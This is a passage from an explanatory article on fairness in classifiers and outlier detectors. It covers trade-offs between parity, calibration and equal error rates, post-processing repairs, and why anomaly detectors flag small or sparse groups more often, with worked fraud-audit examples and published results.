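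With equal precision, flagged people are equally likely to be positives in both groups, but unflagged people are not. Among unflagged people, 7.8% of B are positives, compared with 2.2% of A. If the office treats unflagged claims as safe and, for example, pays them without further checks, the fraudulent share of those claims will be 3.5 times as high for B as for A.

### The cost in accuracy

A perfect detector flags 400 people in A and 200 in B, which violates parity because the flag rates are 5% and 10%. Any detector with equal flag rates must therefore make errors if base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate here is the share of its members that the detector classifies wrongly, whether by flagging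 a negative or missing a positive.

The proof takes two steps. In any group, the number of flags minus the number of positives equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. The total number of errors is at least as large as that difference, so

error rate ≥ |flag rate − base rate|

Under parity, both groups have the same flag rate, q. One group's error rate is at least the distance from q to its base rate, and so is the other's. Wherever q lies, these two distances add up to at least the distance between the base rates:

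error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |q − p_A| + |q − p_B| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. In the running example, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 5%, so at least one of them is 2.5% or higher.

No better bound is possible in general. Zhao and Gordon show this with an extreme case in which everyone in one group is a positive and nobody in the other is. Flagging everybody makes the flag rates equal and gives error rates of 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, which add up to exactly the difference in base rates. Less extreme cases can reach the bound too. An office does so if it ranks every positive in each group above every negative and flags the same share of both groups from the top down, with that share between the two base rates.

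| Flag rate in both groups | Total flags | Positives found | Positives found without parity | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0% | 5% | 100 |
| 6% | 600 | 520 | 600 | 1% | 4% | 160 |
| 7.5% | 750 | 550 | 600 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 5% | 0% | 400 |

The error rates add up to 5 points in every row, but the total number of errors varies because A is four times as large as B. A designer who minimised total errors would choose a flag rate of 5%. All the errors would then fall on B, where the detector would miss 100 of the 200 positives while finding every positive in A. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can be small even when a minority group has a large error rate.

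In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) suggest reading the theorem as "a certain uncertainty principle in fairness", but the limit is often less restrictive than that phrase suggests. In the COMPAS data, the base rates differ by 12 points, so with equal flag rates the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 12 points. At ProPublica's cut-off, they already add up to about 69 points. The theorem rules out a perfect detector with equal flag rates, but it does not imply that equalizing flag rates would increase the errors of a detector as inaccurate as COMPAS.

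Error rates are also a poor guide when the property is rare. The original detector in the running example makes 880 errors, while flagging nobody would make only 600. An office that wants to find fraud will care more about how many positives it finds with the audits it can afford than about its error rate.

By that measure, the loss from parity depends on how many audits the office can do. With the perfect ranking and 500 audits, it finds 500 positives with or without parity. With 1,000 audits, it finds all 600 either way. The loss is greatest at 600 audits, exactly enough to check every positive. Parity then requires 480 audits in A, which has only 400 positives, and 120 in B, which has 200. The office therefore audits 80 innocent members of A and misses 80 fraudsters in B.

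## How much conflict remains when the conditions hold only approximately

The theorems so far concern exact equality, which real detectors almost never achieve and no auditor could confirm from a sample. An office might accept error rates that differ between groups by two or three percentage points. Whether the conflicts remain under that tolerance depends largely on how rare the property is and on whether the office measures the gap as a difference or a ratio. For example, false positive rates of 0.7% and 1.4% differ by less than one point, but innocent people in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged.

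### Tolerances for calibrated scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their result, Theorem 1.2. Suppose that calibration and both balance conditions hold to within a proportion ε. Then either positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), which is nearly perfect prediction, or the groups' base rates differ by at most f(ε). The theorem states only that f(ε) goes to zero as ε does, so a reader cannot tell whether a tolerance of 5% forces near-perfect prediction or forces nothing. The proof supplies the function:

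f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

The square root makes this guarantee weak. In the running example, f(ε) reaches the 5-point difference in base rates when ε is only 0.25%. At any larger ε, the base rates count as approximately equal, so the theorem places no constraint on the score. For the COMPAS data, where base rates differ by 12 points, the same happens once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

A step inside the proof is much stronger, because it compares the groups' odds of being positive instead of subtracting their base rates. If y is the average score of A's positives, then

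odds in B × ((1 − ε)² − y) ≤ odds in A × (1 + ε − y)

The odds of being positive are 1/9 in B and 1/19 in A. Solving for y shows that A's positives must have an average score of at least 0.95 with a tolerance of 1%, 0.77 with 5% and 0.55 with 10%. This minimum disappears only when the tolerance reaches about 24%. The calibrated score built earlier gave positives an average of 0.40, so it cannot satisfy all three conditions to within 10%.

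Proportional tolerances are strict when scores are low. That score's average for negatives is more than twice as high in group B as in group A, but the difference is only 3.5 percentage points, so an office that tolerated a difference of 5 points would find no violation.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove approximate versions with absolute tolerances. For calibrated scores, their argument rests on an exact equation, which in the running example is

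10% × gap between positives' averages + 90% × gap between negatives' averages = 5 points × (1 − y + x)

Here x and y are the average scores of A's negatives and positives, and each gap is B's figure minus A's. The right side is at most 5 points, since a calibrated score is never worse than giving everyone the base rate. The gap is therefore small if only the negatives' averages differ, but large if only the positives' differ, because the positives' gap has a weight of just 10%. In the earlier example, positives averaged 0.43 in A and 0.73 in B.

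The approximate result for parity and calibration is simpler. The difference in average scores plus the difference in calibration error must be at least the difference in base rates, which is 5 points here.

### A bound for yes-or-no flags

For flags, the conflict between parity and equal error rates has a similar bound. In the identity used earlier to prove that the two are incompatible, the gap in flag rates equals a weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, plus the gap in base rates times A's TPR − FPR. The weighted average cannot be larger in size than the larger of the two gaps. Moving it to the other side and dividing by the gap in base rates gives

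TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in flag rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

with every gap taken as a positive number. Exchanging the groups gives the same limit for B. The left side measures how well the detector distinguishes positives from negatives, from 0 for a lottery to 1 for a perfect detector. When all the gaps are zero, only the lottery is left, as in the exact theorem.

The bound is tight for detectors with equal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola also show that the office can move down the line from any such detector by ignoring it for a random share of people and giving a fixed answer instead. Doing this for half of people would halve both TPR − FPR and the gap in flag rates, and error rates would stay equal.

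At ProPublica's cut-off, COMPAS had a TPR − FPR of 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants. Under the bound, a classifier that accurate must have gaps totaling at least 3.5 points (0.29 × 12). COMPAS's gaps were 24 points in flag rates and 21 points in false positive rates, which together are about 13 times the minimum. The theorem therefore explains why COMPAS had some gap, but it accounts for little of the gap's size.

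### Which conflicts fade when positives are rare

The minimum gap shrinks with the difference in base rates, and the base rates of rare properties can differ only slightly in absolute terms. With base rates of 5% and 10%, the bound allows a perfect detector once the gaps total 5 points. But the bound does not limit the gap in precision. The first detector in the running example has equal flag rates, equal true positive rates and false positive rates only 2.9 points apart, so it meets a 5-point tolerance on all three, yet its precision is 30% in A and 60% in B.

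The table compares the running example with a case where the property is ten times rarer. In both cases, the detector finds 60% of A's positives with a precision of 30%.

| Rates kept equal | Rate that differs | Gap with base rates of 5% and 10% | Gap with base rates of 0.5% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | Flag rate | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Flag rate, true positive rate | False positive rate | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |
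| Precision, true positive rate | False positive rate | 8.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Flag rate, precision | Positives among the unflagged | 5.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Flag rate, true positive rate | Precision | 30 points | 30 points |
| Both error rates | Precision | 17.5 points | 16.3 points |
| Precision, false positive rate | True positive rate | 31.6 points | 30.2 points |
| Flag rate, precision | True positive rate | 30 points | 30 points |

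As the property becomes rarer, the gaps between groups shrink in rates that divide by the number of members, negatives or unflagged members. These counts stay large, so a few extra flags barely change the rates. Precision divides by the number of flags, and the true positive rate divides by the number of positives. Both of these counts fall with the property, so the gaps in these two rates stay about the same.

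A designer can therefore confine the conflict to measures on which the groups differ by little in absolute terms. Suppose the base rates are 0.5% in group A and 1% in group B, and a detector has a precision of 30% and a true positive rate of 60% in both. It flags 1% of A and 2% of B, its false positive rates are 0.7% and 1.4%, and 0.2% and 0.4% of unflagged people are positives. With a tolerance of one percentage point, this useful, imperfect detector satisfies parity, separation and sufficiency together. Members of B would still be audited at twice the rate of members of A, and the same ratio would hold among innocent people.

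Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* for measuring ratios because differences can hide large relative gaps. If one group's risk exceeds another's by a fixed amount, the ratio between them is 1 plus that amount divided by the lower risk, so it grows without limit as the lower risk approaches zero. Two negligible risks can also have a large ratio by chance, so Than sets a minimum for the denominator. Which measure suits an office depends on the consequences of a flag. For one innocent person, a risk of 1.4% instead of 0.7% may matter little, but across a million innocent people it means 7,000 more audits.

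Rarity does not make base rates easier to preserve. Overall precision exceeds prevalence by 30 points in the running example and by 35.4 points in the rarer case. Relaxing parity hardly helps either, since shifting flags between groups can add at most 4 points to precision. If a detector's overall precision is 36%, its precision in some group must therefore exceed that group's base rate by at least 26 points, however unequal its flag rates.

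### How many detectors almost satisfy everything

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) start from the tolerances. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that the impossibility theorems have led people to give up on satisfying several conditions at once.

They first treat accuracy (the share of people classified correctly) together with the false positive and false negative rates. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by d, then the two error rates within a group can differ by at most 2γ/d. On a square with one error rate on each axis, the combinations that qualify form a band around the diagonal, with area

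4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates of 30% and 50%, the band covers 75% of the square. In the running example, a tolerance of 2.5 points is enough to cover the whole square. These areas include all possible combinations of rates, even those of worthless detectors, so they don't show how likely a developer is to build a good detector.

For precision and the two error rates, Bell and colleagues found no such formula, so they counted solutions by computer on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all where the base rates were equal, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, solutions were plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

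In the running example, group A keeps its precision of 30%, true positive rate of 60% and false positive rate of 7.4%. A detector for group B with a precision of 35% and a true positive rate of 55% has a false positive rate of 11.3%. The groups differ by at most 5 percentage points on each measure, but an innocent member of B is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of A.

Bell and colleagues found fewer solutions at low base rates (10% and 20%) than at higher ones (40% and 50%). This seems to contradict the table above, but it is partly an effect of their grid, which included only whole percentages and so left out false positive rates such as 0.7% and 1.4%.

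Their second test used five real datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes and the American census. For each outcome and each way of grouping people, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to flag that kept all three gaps within limits and had precision of at most 70%. It tried sets of different sizes, measured as a share of the dataset, and found one that met these conditions in 29 of 32 cases.

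| Outcome and grouping | Base rates | List lengths that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian mathematics exam, rural and urban | 39.9%, 28.1% | 5% to 90% |
| Long commutes in New York, four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90.1%, 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0%, 8.6% | None |
| Ukrainian language exam, female and male | 4.3%, 10.7% | None |

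The last row, which is the closest to the running example, is a failure. Yet a list of 5% of the students could have had a precision of 70% and a true positive rate of 48% in both groups, with false positive rates of 0.9% and 2.4%. A tolerance of 5 points would have allowed that, so the limits in this test were presumably tighter or applied to ratios, in which case the conflict remains even when the property is rare.

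The 29 successes are also weaker than they look, because the program used the true labels to choose whom to flag. Bell and colleagues point out that if a suitable list exists, some function must produce it, since a function could store the answer for each person. Such a model is therefore mathematically possible, but they leave open whether anyone could learn it from the features.

The theorems still hold exactly, but these results contradict the common reading that an office must pick one fairness condition and abandon the rest when base rates differ between groups.

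### Equalising error rates after training

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a way to equalise error rates between groups by post-processing, which changes a model's outputs without retraining it. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group and chooses between thresholds at random where no fixed threshold gives the right rates.

The first detector in the running example finds 60% of the positives in both groups, with false positive rates of 7.4% in A and 4.4% in B. If the office has only the flags to work with, it can equalise the false positive rates by making the detector worse in B. It picks one in 19 members of B at random, about 105 people, ignores their original flags, and flags a random 60% of them instead. The true positive rate in B stays at 60% on average, and the false positive rate rises to 7.4%. The office now flags about 253 members of B instead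 of 200, but still finds 120 positives on average.

The repair requires true labels to measure the error rates. It also uses each person's group to make decisions, which treatment parity forbids. It doesn't preserve calibration, so it doesn't conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

Matsui Smola and Smola use the same kind of rule to find the best detector for any amount of unfairness. Their method has three steps:

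1. Train a model to estimate each person's probability of being a positive, and apply it to people it was not trained on.
2. In each group, draw the threshold at random, giving each possible threshold a weight. The group's flag rate and error rates are then weighted averages of the rates at the separate thresholds.
3. Choose the weights that maximise TPR − FPR while keeping the gap in flag rates plus the larger gap in error rates within a budget.

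Because every rate is a weighted average, the third step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The experiments used income data from the Adult dataset, COMPAS and Californian census records, with each dataset split at random ten times. The last column below shows TPR − FPR multiplied by the difference in base rates, which is the gap in flag rates when error rates are equal.

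| Data | Groups | Difference in base rates | Best TPR − FPR in the two groups | TPR − FPR with equal error rates | Gap in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | 19.9 points | 0.73 and 0.63 | 0.63 | 12.6 points |
| COMPAS | Black and white | 13.2 points | 0.37 and 0.31 | 0.31 | 4.0 points |
| California | White and non-white | 8.6 points | 0.64 and 0.64 | 0.64 | 5.5 points |

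Equalizing error rates did not lower TPR − FPR for the harder-to-predict group in any of the 30 combinations of dataset and split. The other group's TPR − FPR fell to the same level, a drop of about 17% on COMPAS and 1% in California.

These figures come from the records used to choose the thresholds. On new records, total gaps were 1.09 times the minimum set by the bound on Adult and 1.005 times in California, so the rules carried over well. On COMPAS they were 1.87 times the minimum, but the test set was small enough that this could be chance. Matsui Smola and Smola also tested three methods that try to remove group information from the features. None had a total gap below the minimum, since that is mathematically impossible, and most had gaps far larger than their accuracy required.

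The easier group can end up worse off even when base rates are equal. Than's Theorem 1 covers any loss from a decision rule, such as its error rate. Suppose A makes up 80% of cases, and the best possible rule makes errors on 2% of A and 8% of B because B's cases are harder. Its overall error rate is 3.2%. A rule with equal error rates in both groups must have an overall rate of at least 8%, because no rule can bring B's rate below 8%. If A's rate may be as low as half of B's, Than's bound on the overall rate is 4%, and the exact minimum is 4.8%. The theorem gives no useful bound for flag rates alone, since a detector can bring those to zero in both groups by flagging nobody.

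A second theorem shows that when a perfect rule exists but data are limited, for every learning method there is some problem on which the expected ratio between the groups' costs is at least 1/4. A ratio of 1 means equality, so this lower bound does not exclude a fair result, although Than interprets it as unavoidable disparity.

### Keeping scores calibrated

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that an office that wants calibrated scores can still meet one balance condition. The office can equalise across groups the average score of negatives, the average score of positives, or a weighted combination of the two kinds of error. If base rates differ and it equalises two different combinations, the scores must be perfect. The paper also proves that if the scores are approximately calibrated and two such combinations are approximately equal, average errors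 must be close to zero.

The method takes the group with the better scores and makes those scores worse by replacing a randomly chosen share of them with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because the people who receive the base rate are a random sample of the group.

The calibrated scores built earlier from the example's flags gave positives an average of 0.19 in A and 0.38 in B. Replacing a score with B's base rate of 0.10 lowers the average for B's positives, and the share needed to bring it down to 0.19 is

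(0.38 − 0.19) / (0.38 − 0.10) = 68%

The office would discard what it knew about two-thirds of group B. The average score among negatives in B, already higher than in A (0.069 against 0.043), would rise to 0.090, so equalising one kind of error would widen the gap in the other. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated scores can do better unless the office can improve the scores in A.

Sometimes even this is impossible. The score of 0.4 or 0 gave negatives an average of 0.032 in A and 0.067 in B. To equalise them, the office would have to make A's scores worse, but even giving everyone in A the base rate would raise A's average only to 0.05. Pleiss and colleagues met the same obstacle with COMPAS, where matching the average score of non-reoffenders would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all the same score. On income data, they equalised errors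 for high earners between women and men, but the gap for low earners grew. On heart disease data, where they weighted missed cases three times as heavily as false alarms, the two age groups already had similar weighted error rates, so little had to change.

They conclude that an office may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) offers another way to combine the two, requiring calibration in the scores and equal error rates in the decisions that a separate official makes with them. Because the scores are calibrated, the official can apply one threshold to everyone. A designer who anticipates that threshold can shape the scores so that the decisions have equal error rates.

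For example, the detector repaired with lots is right about 30% of the people it flags in A and 47.5% in B. Among the people it doesn't flag, 2.2% in A and 4.6% in B are positives. If the designer reports these four percentages as scores, the scores are calibrated within each group. An official who flags everyone with a score above 25% then has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 7.4% in both groups, without knowing anyone's group.

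The average scores still differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem requires. The arrangement also depends on the official's threshold, since at 40% the same official would flag nobody in A. And the designer had to use group membership to produce the scores.

### Post-processing on eight sets of data

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn, on eight prediction tasks, two of which used the same data. The tool sets thresholds by group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. Narla compared the largest gap in flag rates between any two groups before and after using the tool to try to equalise the rates.

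The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and task where it began above 20 points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5 points. Narla recommends checking the initial gap before applying a constraint.

Most of the failures at the high end came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and groups of that size determined the largest gap. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap shrank in 13 of 14 cases. In the remaining case, it rose from 23.5 points to 36.3 because the tool had chosen thresholds on the training records, which the model had memorised. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

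When flag rates are low, a small gap between groups can still be a large ratio. One model predicted defaults on consumer loans and flagged fewer than 4% of borrowers in every income group. Its largest gap was 2.4 percentage points, so the study classed it as nearly fair. Yet it flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest, although they defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Post-processing changed the ratio to 0.97 by raising the flag rate to about 40% in every group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

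The constraint may not have caused that increase. The tool also replaced the model's usual threshold with one that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, and Narla did not test that change separately. Maximising balanced accuracy is the same as maximising TPR − FPR, the quantity in Matsui Smola and Smola's bound, and it favours flagging many people when positives are rare. In the running example, raising the true positive rate by 11 points and the false positive rate by 10 would count as an improvement, even though the office would find 66 more positives and flag 940 more innocent people.

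## Why outlier detectors flag small groups more often

Most of the repairs described so far need true labels. Users of an outlier detector can measure flag rates without labels, and these rates often differ between groups. Outlier detectors tend to flag members of small groups more often than members of large ones, even when the property they are meant to detect is no more common in the small groups. This happens because of how the detectors calculate their scores.

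### How four detectors score a case

The local outlier factor (LOF) treats each person as a point whose coordinates are the person's features. It finds the point's k nearest neighbours, where the user chooses k, and averages the distances to them. If a neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour is farther from it than the point is, LOF uses that longer distance instead, which smooths the result. The point's local density is one divided by the average distance. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the point's density, so a score near 1 is normal and a higher score means that the point is more isolated than its neighbours.

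In a group with fewer than k members, everyone must find some of their neighbours in another group. From a derivation by Ding and colleagues, a member of a tight cluster of s people near a much larger cluster has a score of about

s/k + (1 − s/k) × distance between the clusters / usual distance within the larger cluster

Suppose k is 50 and the last ratio is 5. Members of a 10-person cluster then score 4.2, members of a 40-person cluster score 1.8, and members of a cluster of more than 50 score 1. Greater variability matters less because LOF compares people only with their neighbours, but it still leaves more people isolated at the edge of their group.

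An isolation forest cuts the data at random. It picks a feature and a threshold, separates the people above the threshold from those below, and repeats this within each part until everyone is alone. People whom it isolates in few cuts count as outliers. By default it does this 100 times, each time with a random sample of 256 people, and calculates

score = 2^(−average number of cuts / c(n))

Here c(n) is roughly the average number of cuts needed to isolate one person among n, which is 10.2 for 256 people. In the running example, a sample of 256 contains about 205 members of A and 51 of B. If the first cut separates the groups, isolating a person takes about 9.8 more cuts in A but only 7.0 in B, because B has fewer people to separate. This gives scores of 0.48 in A and 0.58 in B. Members of a more variable group are also easier to isolate, since the chance that a cut falls between two people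 is the distance between them divided by the feature's whole range.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a person's features into a short code and then reconstructs them from that code. The outlier score is the reconstruction error, measured as the squared difference between the original and reconstructed features. Training minimises the sum of these errors over everyone, so large groups count for more. With 8,000 people in A and 2,000 in B, a change that lowers the error by one unit for each member of A reduces the total even if it adds three units for each member of B. A highly variable group is also harder to compress, which raises its errors further.

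Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a neural network to map normal cases as close as possible to a fixed centre, usually the average of the network's outputs. The score is the squared distance from that centre, so a group's average score is its variance plus the squared distance between its mean and the centre. More variable groups score higher on average, and so do smaller groups, because the centre lies closer to the larger group's mean. If B makes up a fifth of the cases and its mean is one unit from A's, the centre is 0.2 units from A's mean and 0.8 from B's. The squared distances are 0.04 and 0.64, so this part of the average score is 16 times as large for B. If the groups were the same size, it would be equal for both.

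### Group size in simulated and real data

Shekhar and colleagues simulated two groups with two features, starting with equal sizes and then making one group relatively smaller. As the sizes became more unequal, the smaller group's scores rose, and so did its flag rate relative to the larger group's.

They also ran an ordinary autoencoder, without any fairness correction, on several datasets. In each dataset, they set the share of true outliers at 5% in both groups and made one group about four times as large as the other. The detector was not given group membership.

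| Data and outliers sought | Larger group | Smaller group | Flag rate, larger | Flag rate, smaller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with one feature that marks the group | Simulated | Simulated | 2.6% | 12.8% | 4.9 |
| Abusive tweets | Mainstream dialect | African-American dialect | 3.7% | 10.2% | 2.8 |
| Late credit card payments | Over 25 | 25 or under | 4.5% | 6.4% | 1.4 |
| High incomes in census data | Men | Women | 3.6% | 4.3% | 1.2 |
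| Advertisements on web pages | Random | Random | 2.9% | 3.2% | 1.1 |

The smaller group had the higher flag rate every time, although base rates were equal. Only 5% of the tweets in African-American dialect were abusive, but the detector flagged 10.2% of all tweets in that dialect, so at least half of those flags were wrong.

The last row is a control. Shekhar and colleagues assigned its advertisements to groups at random, so no feature could reveal the group, and the remaining difference is about one advertisement. Small size raises a group's flag rate only if its members also resemble one another, and differ from everyone else, in features that the detector uses.

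Zhang and Davidson (2021), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, found a similar gap with deep SVDD. They trained it on 16,000 photographs of women and 4,000 of men, all celebrities whom annotators had labelled attractive, and used it to find faces labelled plain. The test set had equal base rates for men and women, but the detector flagged 1,146 men and 854 women.

However, groups of equal size were not always flagged equally often. In another test, the normal cases were images of the digit 3, the anomalies were images of the digit 5, and half of the images had inverted colours. Deep SVDD trained on 6,000 images in each colour scheme but flagged 743 images in one and 1,041 in the other.

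Zhang and Davidson also removed training cases from the larger group until both groups were the same size. This usually made the detectors slightly fairer, but deep SVDD and an autoencoder each met the 80% rule on only one of four datasets. Under this American employment guideline, the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher. Balancing made both detectors less fair on digits from two sources. Deep SVDD had flagged the larger source at a higher rate before balancing, so giving the smaller source more weight may have widened the gap.

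### Four distortions, four detectors

Real datasets mix many differences between groups, so Ding and colleagues studied them separately in simulated data. They began with two groups of 1,000 people and a base rate of 10% in each. Everyone had 15 features: five that revealed the group, five related to being a true outlier and five irrelevant ones. In one version the true outliers formed clusters, as colluding fraudsters might, and in another they were scattered. Ding and colleagues then altered one group in four ways:

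- Sample size: they removed up to 80% of its members at random.
- Missing positives: they removed up to 80% of its true outliers and nobody else.
- Measurement noise: they increased the variance of its relevant and group-revealing features.
- Misreported membership: they had up to 40% of its members claim to belong to the other group and change some of their group-revealing features to match.

Ding and colleagues tested LOF, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and FairOD, an autoencoder with added penalties for unequal flag rates and for changing the ranking within each group. Each detector flagged as many people as there were true outliers. They used the true labels to choose the best settings for LOF and the two autoencoders, so poor tuning does not explain the failures. Anyone using these methods without labels would probably do worse.

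| Change to one group | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sample | Flags the group less | Flags it much more | Flags it more | Little difference |
| Missing positives | Lower precision in the group | Lower precision | Lower precision | Lower precision |
| Noise, clustered outliers | Little difference | Slightly more false positives | Little difference | Little difference |
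| Noise, scattered outliers | More false positives, fewer outliers found | Same | Same | Same |
| Misreported membership, clustered outliers | Flags the group far more | Slightly more false positives | Flags it more | More false positives, though flag rates are closer |

LOF's result for the smaller sample is an exception to the usual pattern. Removing people at random spread the remaining members farther apart, so the group's true outliers stood out less from its ordinary members, and LOF missed more of them. The choice of k probably also mattered. At the most extreme setting the group still had about 200 members, more than the best k of 154, so all of a person's neighbours could come from their own group. With a k of 300, some would have had to come from the other group, and LOF might have flagged the small group more often.

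Misreported membership pushed LOF into that situation. People who changed only some of their group-revealing features matched neither group and formed many tiny clusters, far smaller than LOF's k of 240. LOF flagged these clusters, and beyond a certain level of misreporting it stopped flagging anyone in the other group. The isolation forest performed better because it splits the data on one feature at a time. As long as some of those splits use relevant features, it can separate the true outliers even when the group-revealing features are scrambled.

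Noise had little effect when the outliers were clustered, because a cluster remains distinct even if its points spread out. When the outliers were scattered, ordinary members with noisy measurements ended up at the edges of the group, where the true outliers were, and all four detectors confused the two. Raising a group's measurements on the relevant features by a constant, to imitate systematic overestimation, did no harm if the groups were far enough apart in the features that revealed membership.

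Precision was lower after positives went missing partly because equal error rates give lower precision where positives are rarer. If two groups each have 900 ordinary members and 100 outliers, removing 80% of the outliers from one group leaves it with 20. A detector that found 80% of the outliers and wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary members in both groups would then have a precision of 47% in the group with 20 outliers and 82% in the group with 100.

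### A mismatch between the detector and the data

Ding and colleagues argue that better data collection would not solve the problem, because each distortion in these experiments resembles a difference that can occur naturally. Incomes may be more spread out in one group than in another. Categories such as "Asian" or "Hispanic" cover many distinct populations, which can look like the small clusters that misreporting produced. In 2011, Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block accounts with uncommon names because they assumed the accounts were fake. Such a rule could penalise people from cultures where first names vary more.

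A detector uses only the data it receives, so it produces the same flags whether the spread in a group's records comes from real variation or from noise. Ding and colleagues got much the same results when they gave the two groups different base rates from the start instead of deleting outliers.

They also prove that a difference in spread is enough to cause detection errors, even when group sizes and base rates are equal. Suppose that each group has a cluster of 100 true outliers six units from its ordinary members, and that LOF uses a k of 240. By the formula above, the outliers score 3.9 if ordinary members are one unit apart, 2.2 if they are two units apart, and 1 if they are six units apart. At a score of 1, LOF can't distinguish the outliers from ordinary members. An isolation forest instead flags too many members of a sparse group, because it separates them more easily.

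The best evidence for Ding and colleagues' view is that LOF and isolation forests err in opposite directions on the same data. If biased data were the whole explanation, both methods should err in the same direction. LOF treats a point as an outlier if it is sparse compared with its neighbours, whereas an isolation forest compares it with the whole dataset, so a group that is sparse throughout meets only the isolation forest's criterion. The simulations used simple bell-shaped distributions and one distortion at a time, so it is less clear how often this happens in practice.

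Where the data are accurate, cleaning them can't close the gap, so any correction has to change the detector or its thresholds.

### Counting suspicious matches

Some screening systems check each person against a list of suspicious indicators, rather than measuring distance or density, and flag anyone whose number of matches reaches a threshold. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows that small differences in how often innocent people match these indicators can produce very large differences in how often the system flags them.

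If an innocent person matches each of k indicators with a small probability p, their number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean kp. Suppose there are 100 indicators and two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. Residents of the less closely watched neighbourhood match each indicator with a probability of 0.5%, and residents of the other with a probability of 2%, so they average 0.5 and 2 matches. If the system flags anyone with at least three matches, it flags 1.4% of the first neighbourhood and 32.3% of the second, so a fourfold difference in average matches leads to about 22 times as many false alerts.

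Pollanen then built a screening system from American census records of 30,162 people, treating everyone as innocent. The system used 15 indicators, such as self-employment, capital gains and foreign birth. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 indicators on average, about 2.5 times the average of 1.49 for Black women.

| Matches needed for a flag | Asian and Pacific Islander men flagged | Black women flagged | Ratio |
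|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.07% | 107.1 |

The last ratio is based on a single flagged woman among 1,399, and a second would have halved it. The trend is still credible, because Poisson distributions with the same two averages give a ratio of about 90 at seven matches. If an office raised its threshold to avoid flagging innocent people, it would flag fewer of them in both groups. The difference between the groups would fall from 53 percentage points to 8, but the ratio would keep growing.

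This mechanism depends on how many indicators a group's innocent members tend to match, not on the group's size. That number depends on who wrote the list. Pollanen's indicators included high income, a graduate degree and managerial work, and a different selection could have given another group the highest false-alert rate. Pollanen argues that changing thresholds cannot remove the disparity, which is true when everyone has the same threshold. Separate thresholds for each group could bring the false-alert rates closer together, but people with the same number of matches would then be treated differently.

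### What a gap in flag rates can mean

In all these cases, the detector scores innocent people in one group as more unusual than innocent people in another. A higher base rate can produce the same gap in flag rates. In the running example, a detector with equal error rates flags 10% of A (800 people) and 12.6% of B (253 people) because fraud is twice as common in B. The table shows two other ways to get the same number of flags in each group. Group A is unchanged, with a base rate of 5%, and the detector finds 60% of the positives in both groups.

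| | Higher base rate in B | B's innocent members look unusual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate in B | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Flags in B | 253 | 253 | 253 |
| Positives among B's flags | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Innocent members of B flagged | 7.4% | 10.1% | 8.8% |
| Precision in B | 48% | 24% | 36% |

The right response depends on which column is true, but an office without labels cannot tell from its flag counts, which are 800 in A and 253 in B in every column. Equalising the flag rates would reduce an unjustified burden on B's innocent members if they merely look unusual, but it would make equal error rates unequal if B's base rate is higher.

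Equal flag rates are just as ambiguous. LOF can miss true outliers in a sparse group, so the groups could have equal flag rates even if the sparse group has a higher base rate.

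## Building fair outlier detectors without labels

Without labels, a developer can enforce statistical parity but cannot train a detector directly for equal precision or equal error rates. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) describes fairness auditing without labels as underexplored. Since 2020, however, several teams have built outlier detectors that aim to treat groups alike. Most do this by bringing the groups' flag rates or scores closer together.

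### Quotas for each group

The simplest method is a quota. The office scores everyone with an ordinary detector, then flags the highest-scoring 10% of each group, which makes the flag rates equal.

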